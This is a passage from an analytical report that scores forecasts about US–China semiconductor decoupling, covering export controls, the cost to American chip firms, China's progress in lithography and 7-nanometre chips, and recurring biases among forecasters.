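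The 24% is not a separate finding about research. It is the share of American chip revenue that ITIF counts as coming from China, and research falls by the same percentage because ITIF held the ratio of research to revenue fixed. Two of the inputs are also open to question:

- **Research spending.** ITIF starts from $56.2 billion for 2024, but the Semiconductor Industry Association reports $70.0 billion. The gap is as large as the cut that ITIF predicts.
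- **The Chinese market.** The association's factbook describes China as 24% of world sales, which is $151 billion, and ITIF used that. A chart in the same factbook has $185 billion. With the larger figure the loss would be $94 billion and the cut in research 29%.

The assumption of a fixed ratio of research spending to revenue also looks doubtful. In 2025 American chip revenue grew by about 34% but research spending by only 10%. When sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, firms largely kept their research going, so the ratio rose. But a slump that managers expect to end is different from the permanent loss of a market. ITIF also considered its assumption cautious, since firms in trouble might cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue fell.

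ITIF also assumed that Washington would not use the foreign direct product rule, which would leave South Korean, European and Taiwanese firms free to take over the lost sales. Washington has been using the rule since 2020.

The forecast is unresolved because the full break has not happened. In 2025 American firms passed ITIF's five-year projection of revenue without decoupling, $396 billion, which shows only that the boom was larger than ITIF expected. A proper test would require American chip sales in China to stop almost completely for several years. Analysts could then check whether firms that had relied heavily on China cut research by more than similar firms that had not. ITIF's ratio implies that a firm losing 30% of its revenue would cut research by 30%. The American memory maker Micron offers a partial test, since Beijing banned its products from critical infrastructure in 2023 and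 the company plans to stop supplying server chips to China. Analysts could compare its research budget with those of its South Korean competitors.

| Forecast | Did the condition occur? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Varas and Varadarajan: share down 8 points, revenue down 16% | Yes, and Washington went further | Wrong on levels; size of any loss cannot be judged |
| Varas and Varadarajan: share down 18 points under a full ban | No | Cannot be judged |
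| Semiconductor Industry Association: design share down to 36% | Due in 2030 | Cannot be judged yet |
| Rhodium Group: $1.4–5.2 billion of equipment sales lost a year | Largely | Cannot be judged; total sales to China grew |
| ITIF: research down 24% after a full break | No | Cannot be judged |

### Whether the harm is only slow

The industry's best reply is that a few good years are weak evidence, because a technology lead erodes slowly and is hard to win back. Varas and Varadarajan gave telecoms equipment as a precedent. Lucent, Nortel and Motorola led the world in 2000, but their combined revenue fell by 45% in five years. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their research spending also fell by about 45%. Chinese manufacturers, with cheaper equipment that was good enough, had about 20% of the market by 2008 and 38% a decade later. European competitors eventually bought all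 three North American firms.

The precedent supports the link between revenue and research. However, revenue collapsed then because the dot-com bubble burst, while chip firms now have more orders than they can fill. BCG expected most of the harm from existing restrictions by 2023, so the reply that the harm will come later is a new prediction and needs its own date.

ITIF's figures don't show harm growing over time either, although ITIF warns that the American lead would erode. In its tables, the American share after a full break rises from 37.8% in year five to 39.5% in year ten. The share recovers because the model leaves out the effect of lower research spending on later sales outside China, which BCG included.

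CSIS counters that American firms would have lost some of these customers anyway, because China set targets for replacing foreign equipment in 2015, before any of the recent controls. BCG itself estimated that China's industrial plans alone would reduce American firms' share of the world market by two to five percentage points. CSIS also argues that if Washington sold China nuclear submarines, the extra money for American research would matter less than the chance for Chinese engineers to take the boats apart. The analogy fits chipmaking machines better than finished chips, which are hard to copy without the machines.

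Yet CSIS also reports the best evidence for the industry's side. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to the Chinese memory maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its production. BCG had predicted this kind of precautionary switching, which can continue for years before it appears in any company's accounts.

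If the controls harm American firms slowly, the harm should appear first in ordinary products such as analogue chips and microcontrollers, which Chinese buyers can get elsewhere, and last in the GPUs that produced the record totals. In 2024, world sales of microcontrollers fell by 22%, while sales of logic chips, which include GPUs, grew by 21%. If the American share of ordinary chip sales in China fell, that would support the industry's case, even in a year when Nvidia doubled its revenue.

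## Whether the controls would stop China making advanced chips

Washington accepted losses for American firms because it expected the controls to slow China down. Forecasts of how much they would slow it are hard to compare, because "catching up in chips" can mean at least four things:

- **Process.** The finest manufacturing process a Chinese factory can run. Engineers name each generation in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.
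- **Output.** The number of good chips that come off the line. This depends on the machines a factory has and on its yield, the share of finished chips that work.
- **Self-sufficiency.** The share of the chips used in China that China makes.
- **Models.** The quality of Chinese AI systems, whatever chips they run on.

A country can do well on one of these and badly on another, but forecasters often treated evidence about one as evidence about the rest.

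### The 70% target

Analysts usually summarize the chip goal of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing adopted in 2015, as 70% self-sufficiency by 2025. The market-research firm IC Insights never thought this likely. In January 2021 it calculated that factories in China had made 15.9% of the chips the country used in 2020, and projected that the share would reach 19.4% in 2025. These figures include foreign-owned factories; Chinese companies alone made only about 6% in 2020.

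A later count using a similar method put the 2023 share at about 23%, so the researchers were at least four points too low and the planners about forty points too high. American firms had about half of chip sales in China in 2024, and few of those chips are made in Chinese factories, so China could not have been close to 70% in 2025.

The plan also set targets for chipmaking equipment. CSIS lists several from a September 2015 roadmap, including that China would make half of its 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020 and produce immersion machines, a more advanced type, before 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the state-backed firm expected to do much of this work, built a prototype 90-nanometre machine in 2011 but has sold almost none since. Chinese firms had immersion prototypes by 2025 but were not producing them commercially. Both targets were badly wrong as forecasts,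 but a government target is partly an instruction to industry, and the officials who set these may not have believed them.

### The 7-nanometre surprise

In July 2022 engineers who took apart a bitcoin-mining machine found a chip that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre-class process. A year later Huawei put a more complicated chip of that class into its Mate 60 Pro phone. Many people in Washington treated the phone as a shock, but in December 2020 Liang Mong-song, SMIC's co-chief executive, had written that the company had finished developing its 7-nanometre technology and could begin trial production the following April. He wrote this in a resignation letter that soon became public, though he stayed in the job. The mining chip was apparently on sale by the middle of 2021. Liang's claim was believable because, according to the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, he had raised the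 yield of SMIC's 14-nanometre process from 3% to 95% in under a year.

Morris Chang, the founder of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in April 2021 that mainland factories were about five years behind TSMC. TSMC began 7-nanometre production in 2018. SMIC's first chip of that class followed three or four years later, and the Huawei phone five years later. Chang therefore overestimated how long China would take to make such a chip, but he was about right on how long it would take to make one for a popular product.

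American officials shifted their argument to how many such chips China could make. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who was visiting China when the phone went on sale, told Congress that September that she had no evidence that China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Her statement was narrower than it sounded, since Huawei went on to sell the phone in large numbers, but China's output of AI chips has turned out to be limited.

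CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes SMIC's 7-nanometre chips to lithography machines that Chinese firms had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions took effect, and adds that persistent claims of a 5-nanometre process have proved false. SMIC has been trying to reach 5 nanometres but apparently has not achieved a usable yield. Forecasters who expected the controls to hold China at 14 nanometres had overlooked the equipment already in the country.

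### What share of SMIC's sales would be modern chips

A factory's revenue shows which chips it sells in quantity, whereas process milestones depend on a single chip. In August 2021 Foretell asked what share of SMIC's revenue would come from chips of 28 nanometres or finer. People in the industry treat 28 nanometres as the line between mid-range and high-end chips. The crowd's middle forecast for late 2021 was 12.5%. The actual share was 15.1% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *How will the percentage of SMIC revenue from 28 nm chips*, 2021).

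The 30 forecasters spread their probabilities over 12 ranges and put 18% on the correct one, 15–20%. Their Brier score was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. Equal probabilities on every range would have scored 0.92. On the ranked score, the crowd got 0.08 and equal probabilities would have got 0.09. The crowd put its largest probability, 21%, on the range just below the correct one. If SMIC's share had been 0.2 points lower, it would have fallen in that range, and the same forecast would have scored slightly better.

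The forecasters could have done better with arithmetic. The question covered the full year, and SMIC had already reported shares of 6.9% and 14.5% for the first two quarters. If the share had stayed at 14.5%, the annual figure would have been about 13%, so the middle forecast of 12.5% implied a small decline in the second half. Instead, the share rose above 18% in both remaining quarters, during a worldwide chip shortage. Forecasters on the site made the same kind of error about Chinese equipment imports that year.

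The crowd expected the share to rise to 21.7% in late 2023 and 33.2% in the first half of 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive still lists these longer-range forecasts as unresolved.

### An expert panel and a crowd on lithography

To expand 7-nanometre production without imports, China needs to make its own immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. These can reach 7 nanometres by printing a layer in several passes. To go much further, China needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells and which no Chinese factory has been able to buy. Forecasts about these machines are therefore also forecasts of how advanced China's chips will be, and how many it will make, a few years later.

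RAND set up a direct comparison of experts and a crowd on this subject. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow there, helped write two questions, which opened on 22 October 2024 and closed at the end of November. They asked whether an organisation based in China would produce:

- immersion machines able to process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026;
- EUV machines able to process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030.

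Each threshold was roughly half the speed of ASML's newest model, and machines for research, prototypes or demonstrations did not count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative did not score participants, because the people who wanted the answers cared about a longer period than the forecasting window. The plan was to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compared forecasts from an expert panel and a crowd. The experts used the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see a summary of the group's reasoning and then revise their estimates. The crowd just entered probabilities on a website. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the same title, the two groups identified similar factors, and the panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had.

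The panel's win over the crowd rests on the question about immersion machines, the only one with an outcome as of May 2026. On RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave 37% to yes. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a 28-nanometre immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a firm linked to Huawei, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. That falls short of RAND's criteria, so the answer was no. The crowd's Brier score was 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a forecast of no change would have scored 0. The panel was closer on this question, but a single question can't show that Delphi panels forecast Chinese technology better than crowds do.

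The crowd's other forecast looks more doubtful. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), it gave a 45% chance that one would produce high-volume EUV machines before 2030. EUV machines are much harder to build than the immersion machines China still lacked.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, compares China's progress with ASML's history and makes two estimates of when China will produce each type of machine commercially. The first starts from the year China began development and adds the time the world industry needed to get from first development to commercial production. The second matches China's best prototype of 2025 to an ASML machine of the same standard and adds the years ASML needed from there.

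| Machine | Method | Calculation | Commercial production in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, for 7 nm | Industry history | 2002 + 30, or 2011 + 27 | 2032–2038 |
| Immersion, for 7 nm | Matching prototypes | 2025 + 8, or 2025 + 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, for 5 nm | Industry history | 2015 + 23, or 2021 + 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, for 5 nm | Matching prototypes | 2025 + 12, or 2025 + 14 | 2037–2039 |

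The starting years are judgment calls. SMEE was founded in 2002 and sold its first early-generation ultraviolet machine in 2011, while China's EUV effort might date from the 2015 plan or from about 2021, when Huawei took a central role. ASML's progress was also slow partly because it had little reason to finish a 7-nanometre machine before its customers were ready for 7-nanometre chips, so the table probably overstates how long the engineering takes when the customer is waiting.

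The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China might develop advanced lithography machines faster than ASML did. China knows which approach worked and can skip ASML's dead ends, it has hired former ASML engineers and hacked the company, and it can take apart the machines it already owns. But Chinese suppliers are weak in optics and materials. Domestic firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that even the older ultraviolet machines need.

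Forecasts from people in the industry vary widely. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic immersion machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast is less bold than it sounds, because ASML had machines that could be called "pre-commercial" from 2006, 13 years before chipmakers used EUV in commercial production.

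China built an EUV prototype in 2025, partly from second-hand ASML parts. It can produce EUV light but not working chips. According to people close to the project, in an account on the industry forum SemiWiki, the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but 2030 is more realistic. Many analysts had expected this to take a decade, so even 2030 would be years early, but working chips alone would not amount to the mass production that RAND's question requires.

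Whether such a machine counts depends on the question's wording. On Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically* (2023), the median forecast of 27 people was November 2027, a decade before the table's earliest date for EUV machines. The AI Futures Project points out that the question asks for a "fully functional" machine, which a single prototype might satisfy. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2025 to October 2030, so the forecasters may well have had different machines in mind.

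Forecasters did much better on a narrower question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022) asked whether SMEE would list a new lithography machine on its website that year. The crowd's final forecast was 3%, and SMEE didn't list one. However, forecasting stayed open until November, when little of the year was left.

### The Metaculus tournament

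Metaculus' *Chinese AI Chips* (2023), a tournament about China's ability to make its own AI chips, opened in December 2023. It was meant to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A second round, on broader questions about Chinese AI, opened in January 2024. The tournament has 27 questions and no prize money, and runs until 2033.

Two early questions about SMIC drew only eight forecasters each, too few to call a crowd. The user DerMannOhneEigenschaften (2023) asked how many wafers the company would ship in each quarter of 2024 and, in *How much quarterly revenue will SMIC earn from 12" wafers in 2024*, how much it would earn from its largest wafers. Both questions resolved in February 2025. They measured output, which most commentary ignored in favour of the next process milestone.

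Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024) asked whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. The answer was yes, and the median forecast of the 29 participants was 50%. The community's baseline score was −11.3, slightly worse than the zero earned by always answering 50% and roughly what a steady forecast of 46% would have earned. To forecast the order well, participants had to foresee that chip sales would reopen, which depended on Trump and had little to do with Chinese engineering.

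Two related questions close at the end of December 2026. Forecasters gave a 99% chance of a large order of Chinese-made AI chips. If a Chinese firm has trained a frontier model, they gave a 71% chance that a leading Chinese model will have been trained mainly on Chinese chips.

### What economists expected

In an early poll on the subject, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of prominent economists whether they agreed that restricting exports of chips and related equipment to China would substantially improve American technological leadership. Several panellists distinguished between short-run and long-run effects in their comments. David Autor of MIT thought the restrictions would keep China from parity for a while but "surely not in the long run". Bengt Holmström, also of MIT, was sure they would slow China but unsure that they would help American leadership later. Daron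 Acemoglu thought the statement was more likely right than wrong.

The panel returned to the subject after Washington took a stake in Intel in August 2025. Clark Center's *Chip War* gives the results:

| Statement about the next ten years | Result |
|---|---|
| The controls will contribute substantially to maintaining US dominance | 57% uncertain; more disagreed than agreed among the rest |
| The controls will substantially raise China's presence in the industry | 63% agreed, 33% uncertain, 4% disagreed |

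Asked also whether historians would judge that American sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs had made the median American better off, 80% disagreed.

The first two statements can't be scored until about 2035, and will be hard to score even then, because both are claims about what the controls cause. Anil Kashyap of Chicago expected China's presence to grow with or without them, so growth alone would not show that the 63% were right. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, who had once doubted that controls worked, said her own research had persuaded her they had slowed China. She allowed in her comment to the Clark Center that China might come to dominate the industry, but "DESPITE the export controls, not because of them".

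### The case that controls backfire

People who think the controls will backfire argue that cutting off a customer that was content to buy foreign chips gives it a reason to make its own, and gives its government a reason to pay for the attempt. In *CHIPS Act will spur US production but not foreclose China*, a policy brief for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, Hufbauer and Hogan (2022) argue that the restrictions cause Chinese technology firms considerable short-term pain and that China responds by redoubling its self-sufficiency programmes. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, argued in 2021 that export controls would push China towards technological independence and that within 15 years it would be able to do everything itself. He had a commercial interest in selling ASML's machines to China, but he also knew better than almost anyone what building them involved.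 By 2025 Autor saw China's own limits on Nvidia chips as proof that it had decided to break free of American technology, accepting a steep cost now for a large strategic gain later.

The best evidence for this view is what Chinese factories buy. For years they avoided domestic equipment. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its own factory. Since the controls, sales of other Chinese tools, for etching, depositing and cleaning layers of material, have surged. New suppliers improve when factories use their machines, and the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers that they could not win on quality.

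### The case that controls work

Supporters of the controls answer that China wanted independence long before 2018, as its 2015 targets show, and that despite its money and determination it has not built the most difficult machines. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies have kept EUV machines out of China, that Huawei makes only a fraction of what the American-led industry does, and that Chinese AI labs lack the computing power to serve users around the world. Supporters attribute the failures to gaps in the controls. The 2022 rules, for example, still let Chinese chipmakers buy older immersion machines and repurpose them for advanced chips.

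The two camps agree on more than they admit. Most people who expect the controls to backfire accept that they hurt China now, and Goldberg, who thinks they have worked, would not be surprised if China became dominant later. The camps disagree about how soon Chinese suppliers could replace what the controls take away. This makes it hard to decide whether to close the loophole that still lets Chinese factories import one of ASML's older immersion models. These imports help the factories make more 7-nanometre chips, but also mean they don't need Yuliangsheng's machines. Closing the loophole, as a bill in Congress called the MATCH Act would do, should reduce China's output for some years, but it should also give Chinese lithography makers the committed customers they have always lacked. A forecast that considers only the lost output will probably be right for a while.

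### Chips and models in late 2026

China's AI chips remain far behind Nvidia's in both output and quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing output this year. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, even if it meets its published roadmap. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China could compensate by doubling SMIC's capacity and joining several smaller chips in one package. China would still be short of memory.

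Chinese AI models are much closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated the United States and its partners dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models. "Level" is a little generous to China, since its best models still trail the strongest American ones by some months. But that gap is far smaller than the two or three years that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, estimated in May 2024. Within nine months of his estimate, DeepSeek had released a model comparable to one that OpenAI had first shown in September 2024.

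| Forecast | Measure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese planners, 2015: 70% by 2025 | Self-sufficiency | Wrong, far too high |
| IC Insights, 2021: 19.4% in 2025 | Self-sufficiency | Nearly right, a few points low |
| Chinese planners, 2015: immersion machines before 2025 | Process | Wrong |
| Liang, 2020: 7 nm trial production in 2021 | Process | Right |
| Chang, 2021: five years behind | Process and output | Too long for the first chip, right for a phone |
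| Raimondo, 2023: no sign of 7 nm at scale | Output | Wrong for phones, right so far for AI chips |
| Hufbauer and Hogan, 2022: China redoubles its efforts | Self-sufficiency | Right on effort; result cannot be judged |
| Wennink, 2021: China does it all itself in 15 years | Process | Due in 2036 |
| Epoch AI, 2026: Huawei three to four years behind | Output and quality | Due in 2030 |
| Schmidt, 2024: US two or three years ahead | Models | Wrong |

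Good Chinese AI models are weak evidence that China can make advanced chips, because Chinese labs have relied heavily on American ones. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, and other labs rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which Washington restricted in November 2026. That month The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI lab, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in making the new rule look harmful, but if the rule does cut it off, the forecast can be checked against its next two release dates. Those dates will also show how much of China's strength in models depended on chips it could not make.

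## Which errors recur

Eric Schmidt's estimate of the American lead in AI models proved wrong within nine months, but one miss is weak evidence about forecasters in general. An error counts as a bias only if several people make it independently and in the same direction. The table covers 46 forecasts by experts and officials and 33 by crowds. A verbal forecast counts as right if it has held so far for everything it covered, and a crowd forecast counts as right if the answer the crowd thought most likely came true. The table leaves out unresolved crowd questions and two others, on Nvidia's A800 and on AI software, whose results depend on how one reads the wording.

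| Type of question | Forecasts | Gradable | Right | How the others missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts: would decoupling come? | 14 | 13 | 8 (62%) | 3 expected too little separation, 2 too much |
| Officials: would cooperation last? | 10 | 7 | 2 (29%) | 2 expected too little separation, 3 too much |
| Experts: export controls | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 1 expected too little separation, 1 too much |
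| Experts: cost to American firms | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 overstated the loss |
| Experts: China's progress in chips and AI | 11 | 9 | 1 (11%) | 5 underrated China, 2 overrated it, 1 unclear |
| Crowds: export controls | 11 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 3 expected controls to last or widen |
| Crowds: trade and chip sales, 2020–2022 | 11 | 11 | 4 (36%) | 6 too low, 1 too high |
| Crowds: trade, 2024–2025 | 4 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 split evenly with a range that was too high |
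| Crowds: China's chip industry | 5 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 1 too low, 1 at exactly 50% |
| Crowds: research ties and public opinion | 2 | 2 | 0 | Both expected friendlier relations |

These percentages are not a fair way to rank experts against crowds, because picking the right range out of five is harder than picking the right direction. In the first three rows, six forecasters expected too little separation and six expected too much, so experts as a group did not lean either way.

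### The right direction and the wrong instrument

Of the 16 forecasts by analysts and experts whose policy instrument can be checked, 12 named the right one, three were partly right and one was wrong. These results show little sign of the bias, but most of the 12 named a tool that a government was already using, as Stratfor did when it forecast tighter controls on Huawei in 2020.

Forecasters did much worse when a government adopted a new tool. Five clear cases have occurred since 2020: the foreign direct product rule for Huawei's chips, the China-wide controls of 2022, the 15% share of Nvidia's H20 proceeds, Beijing's claim over foreign goods containing its rare earths, and the American rule on remote access. Of the forecasters in the table, only Rhodium Group anticipated any of them, and it anticipated only the remote-access rule. Farrell and Newman had described the mechanism behind the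 Huawei rule but gave no date.

Forecasts can miss new restrictions because governments tend to change tools when the old one fails. According to *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (2020), the early restrictions on Huawei failed because the company bought chips from Taiwan and South Korea instead, so Washington targeted those suppliers. A forecaster who asked how Huawei could get around those restrictions would have had a better chance of foreseeing the next rule than one who expected more of the same kind.

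Three independent sources made this error. Eurasia Group missed tariffs in 2018 and chip controls in 2018 and 2019, Paulson overlooked how far American rules could reach into allied countries, and Foretell's staff wrote a question that counted listings of individual chipmakers.

### Treating decoupling as all or nothing

The error with the widest support is being right about some links between the two countries and wrong about others. It appears in eight verbal forecasts from six sources: Xi, the Guangzhou panel, Eurasia Group (twice), Paulson (twice), Guterres and Georgieva. Some predicted too little decoupling and others too much. Xi and the panel were right about the economy as a whole but wrong about advanced chips, while Guterres expected separate currencies and trade rules that have not appeared.

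Even specialists who divided the subject into parts used categories that were too broad. Khan and Page's four scenarios, for example, treated all chips as one product.

Joint research is a useful check because it moved in the opposite direction from trade. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), 106 forecasters gave a 44% chance that the share would be between 17% and 19% in 2021. It was between 15% and 17%, which they had given a 21% chance. Their Brier score was 0.89, worse than the 0.80 they would have scored by giving every range the same probability. Their median forecast was 18.4% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author*, 2021). In the same winter, Foretell's users expected too little trade with China and too much joint research. Anyone who assumed that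 trade and research had decoupled to the same extent would have been wrong about at least one of them.

One reason to doubt this bias is that a broad claim will nearly always get a mixed grade. A statement about "the two economies" covers so many links that some are bound to go the other way, so the grade may reflect the breadth of the claim more than a mistaken belief. Guterres, Georgieva and, in one of the two cases, Paulson were also issuing warnings, which people seldom hedge sector by sector. Paulson in 2019, Eurasia Group in 2024 and Rhodium Group in 2025 did separate the sectors, and all three got the direction right.

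### Expecting trade to fall too soon

Four crowd forecasts of trade flows came in too low: goods trade in 2020 and in 2022, American chip exports in the first half of 2021, and China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2021. For 2020 the crowd's likeliest range was right, but its average was about $50 billion short. If a miss is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all four land on the same side is

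2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

The factor of two is there because four forecasts that were all too high would have looked equally biased. A one-in-eight chance is weak evidence, since researchers commonly look for one in 20 before they take a pattern seriously.

The choice of four questions is also a little arbitrary. Forecasts of goods trade and chip imports in 2021 were too low as well, and six out of six forecasts would miss in the same direction by chance one time in 32. The 2022 questions that stayed open all year add one forecast that was too low, of Chinese chip imports, and one that was too high, of American equipment exports. (The other three count for neither side because the outcome fell in the same range as the crowd's middle forecast.) The probability that at least seven out of eight would miss in the same direction by chance is 2 × 9/256, or about 7%. The probability therefore ranges from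 3% to 12.5%, depending on which questions are included.

A bigger problem is that all these calculations treat the misses as independent. People stuck at home during the pandemic bought goods instead of services, which raised trade in nearly everything at once. Forecasts of world trade were also too low. The business-data firm IHS Markit expected world goods trade to fall by 12.2% in 2020 and grow by 5.6% in real terms in 2021, but it fell by about 8% and then grew by nearly 10%.

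Suppose there was an even chance that some common shock would push all four quantities the same way, and otherwise the misses were independent. The chance of four on one side is then

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/8) = 9/16

which is better than even. Nobody knows the right figure for the shock, but any sizeable one removes most of the evidence. The forecasters overlapped too. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Chinese imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment in 2021* (2020) drew 71 forecasts from 59 people. So did RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Chinese imports of semiconductor chips in 2021* (2020), which opened and closed on the same days, so much the same people probably answered both.

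Counting the whole run as one independent case is fairer. Bremmer and Kupchan's claim in March 2020 that the pandemic was extending decoupling to manufacturing adds little evidence, because the same boom contradicted it. Good Judgment Open's forecasters made the opposite error in early 2025, when they leaned towards a rise in trade just before it collapsed. CSET found no sign in its 16 early questions that the crowd tended to give too much or too little weight to past trends.

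Any of the biases tested here could also be a fluke. Each of the six had a one-in-eight chance of looking real by luck, so the chance that at least one would is 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55%.

### Underrating escalation and allied participation

Several verbal forecasts support the idea that people underestimate escalation. Stratfor foresaw the first tariffs of 2018 but not the further rounds. Eurasia Group thought in 2018 that Trump could change little, and in 2022 it forecast closer integration nine months before the China-wide chip controls. According to Fortune (2021), experts greeted the January 2020 trade deal as the first big step towards ending the trade war. But most of the high tariffs stayed, and China's purchases fell well short of the deal's targets.

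The crowd made the same kind of error on public opinion. In Foretell (2020), forecasters expected 68% of Americans to have an unfavourable view of China in 2022 if Biden won the election, down from about 73%. The Pew Research Center's 2022 survey put the share at 82%.

The evidence on export controls suggests the opposite. One can add up the probabilities that crowds gave to nine events in which controls would spread or survive, and compare the total with the number of those events that happened.

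| Period | Events | Number the crowds expected | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | SMIC listed by October 2020; one of five chipmakers restricted; Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea or another country joins | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2025 | Diffusion rule survives; TSMC barred from selling to all Chinese firms; new broad controls | 1.8 | 0 |

Up to 2023, the crowds forecast the amount of tightening almost exactly, and in 2025 they expected too much. Six events are too few to prove good judgment, and the crowds' accuracy depended partly on the deadlines, since Washington listed SMIC two months after the question about it closed. But crowds that habitually underrated escalation would probably have forecast fewer events than occurred.

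The evidence on whether experts underestimate allied participation comes from a single episode, the January 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. In early March the crowd correctly expected both countries to announce export controls and South Korea to stay out. Of the named experts, Paulson underestimated the allies and Kevin Wolf did not.

### Assuming that controls only tighten

The three forecasts from 2025 are the best evidence of this bias. If the crowds' probabilities had been right and the events independent, the chance that none of the events would happen would have been about 6% (0.34 × 0.40 × 0.45). Rhodium Group's 2023 forecast that the rules would keep tightening as China advanced failed at the same time.

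All of these forecasters erred on the same change, Trump's decision to trade controls away in negotiations, and its scale was hard to foresee from past practice. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the January 2026 rule a "notable recalibration", and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could have allowed exports of up to a million chips. Several forecasters had allowed for something like it. In 2023, Metaculus users gave a 60% chance of a reopening by 2032, and Rhodium Group revised its view six months before the rule. The errors in the four forecasts therefore again count as only one independent case.

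Forecasts of steady loosening could also fail quickly. In September 2025, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* quoted a former official who had worked for both Trump and Biden as saying that export controls "aren't in vogue" and that the administration would not do much on them. About three weeks later, the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule. It suspended that rule after six weeks, but on 16 November 2026 it issued the rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. The prediction is not in the table because the official was unnamed.

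### Favouring one's own country or funder

At first sight, forecasts of China's technical progress show national bias. Five forecasters from outside mainland China underrated it, though IC Insights' estimate of self-sufficiency was only a few points too low. Morris Chang expected the first 7-nanometre chip too late, Gina Raimondo doubted that China could make such chips at scale, and Schmidt put Chinese AI models too far behind. In December 2022 the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast that the October rules would prevent China from buying or making high-performance computing chips, but Huawei went on to make them and Nvidia legally kept selling China reduced versions. Chinese planners set targets far above what their industry achieved, and Yan Xuetong partly blamed national pride for overestimating China's growth.

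Outside forecasters and Chinese planners mostly forecast different things. The outsiders usually underestimated what Chinese engineers were capable of, while the planners overestimated how much of its own demand China could meet. On self-sufficiency, the one measure both groups forecast, the official target missed by much more than the outside estimate, though a target is not purely a forecast. Liang Mong-song of SMIC had an incentive to exaggerate, but he was right about the 7-nanometre process.

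Economists at American universities did not favor their own country either. In the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center poll, few agreed that the controls would do much to preserve American dominance in chips. Forecasters answering lithography questions on a largely American platform were generous to China, giving it a 37% chance of a fast immersion machine before 2026.

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that any forecast of large-scale commercial use of domestic immersion machines in the 2020s needed "strong justification". A month later RANE's *China Mass Production of Immersion DUV Lithography Machines Begins* (2026) relayed a report that Chinese firms had started producing such machines, with about five to ship in 2026 and 20 in 2027, to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. That start is earlier than the 2027 date reported for Yuliangsheng's machine. It does not yet refute the AI Futures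 Project's argument, which concerns machines good enough for 7-nanometre chips. The volume is also small compared with the roughly 180 deep-ultraviolet machines China imported between 2021 and 2024, or about 45 a year.

Only one forecast that might show bias towards a funder has a known outcome, the Boston Consulting Group study for the Semiconductor Industry Association. It overstated how far American firms' sales would fall, which suited an association arguing against broad controls. But the error is visible in the association's own statistics, and part of it came from a surge in demand for AI chips that few people expected in early 2020. The association's design forecast for 2030 and ITIF's model of a full break might one day look equally biased, but neither can be checked against an outcome yet.

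### Other explanations for the pattern

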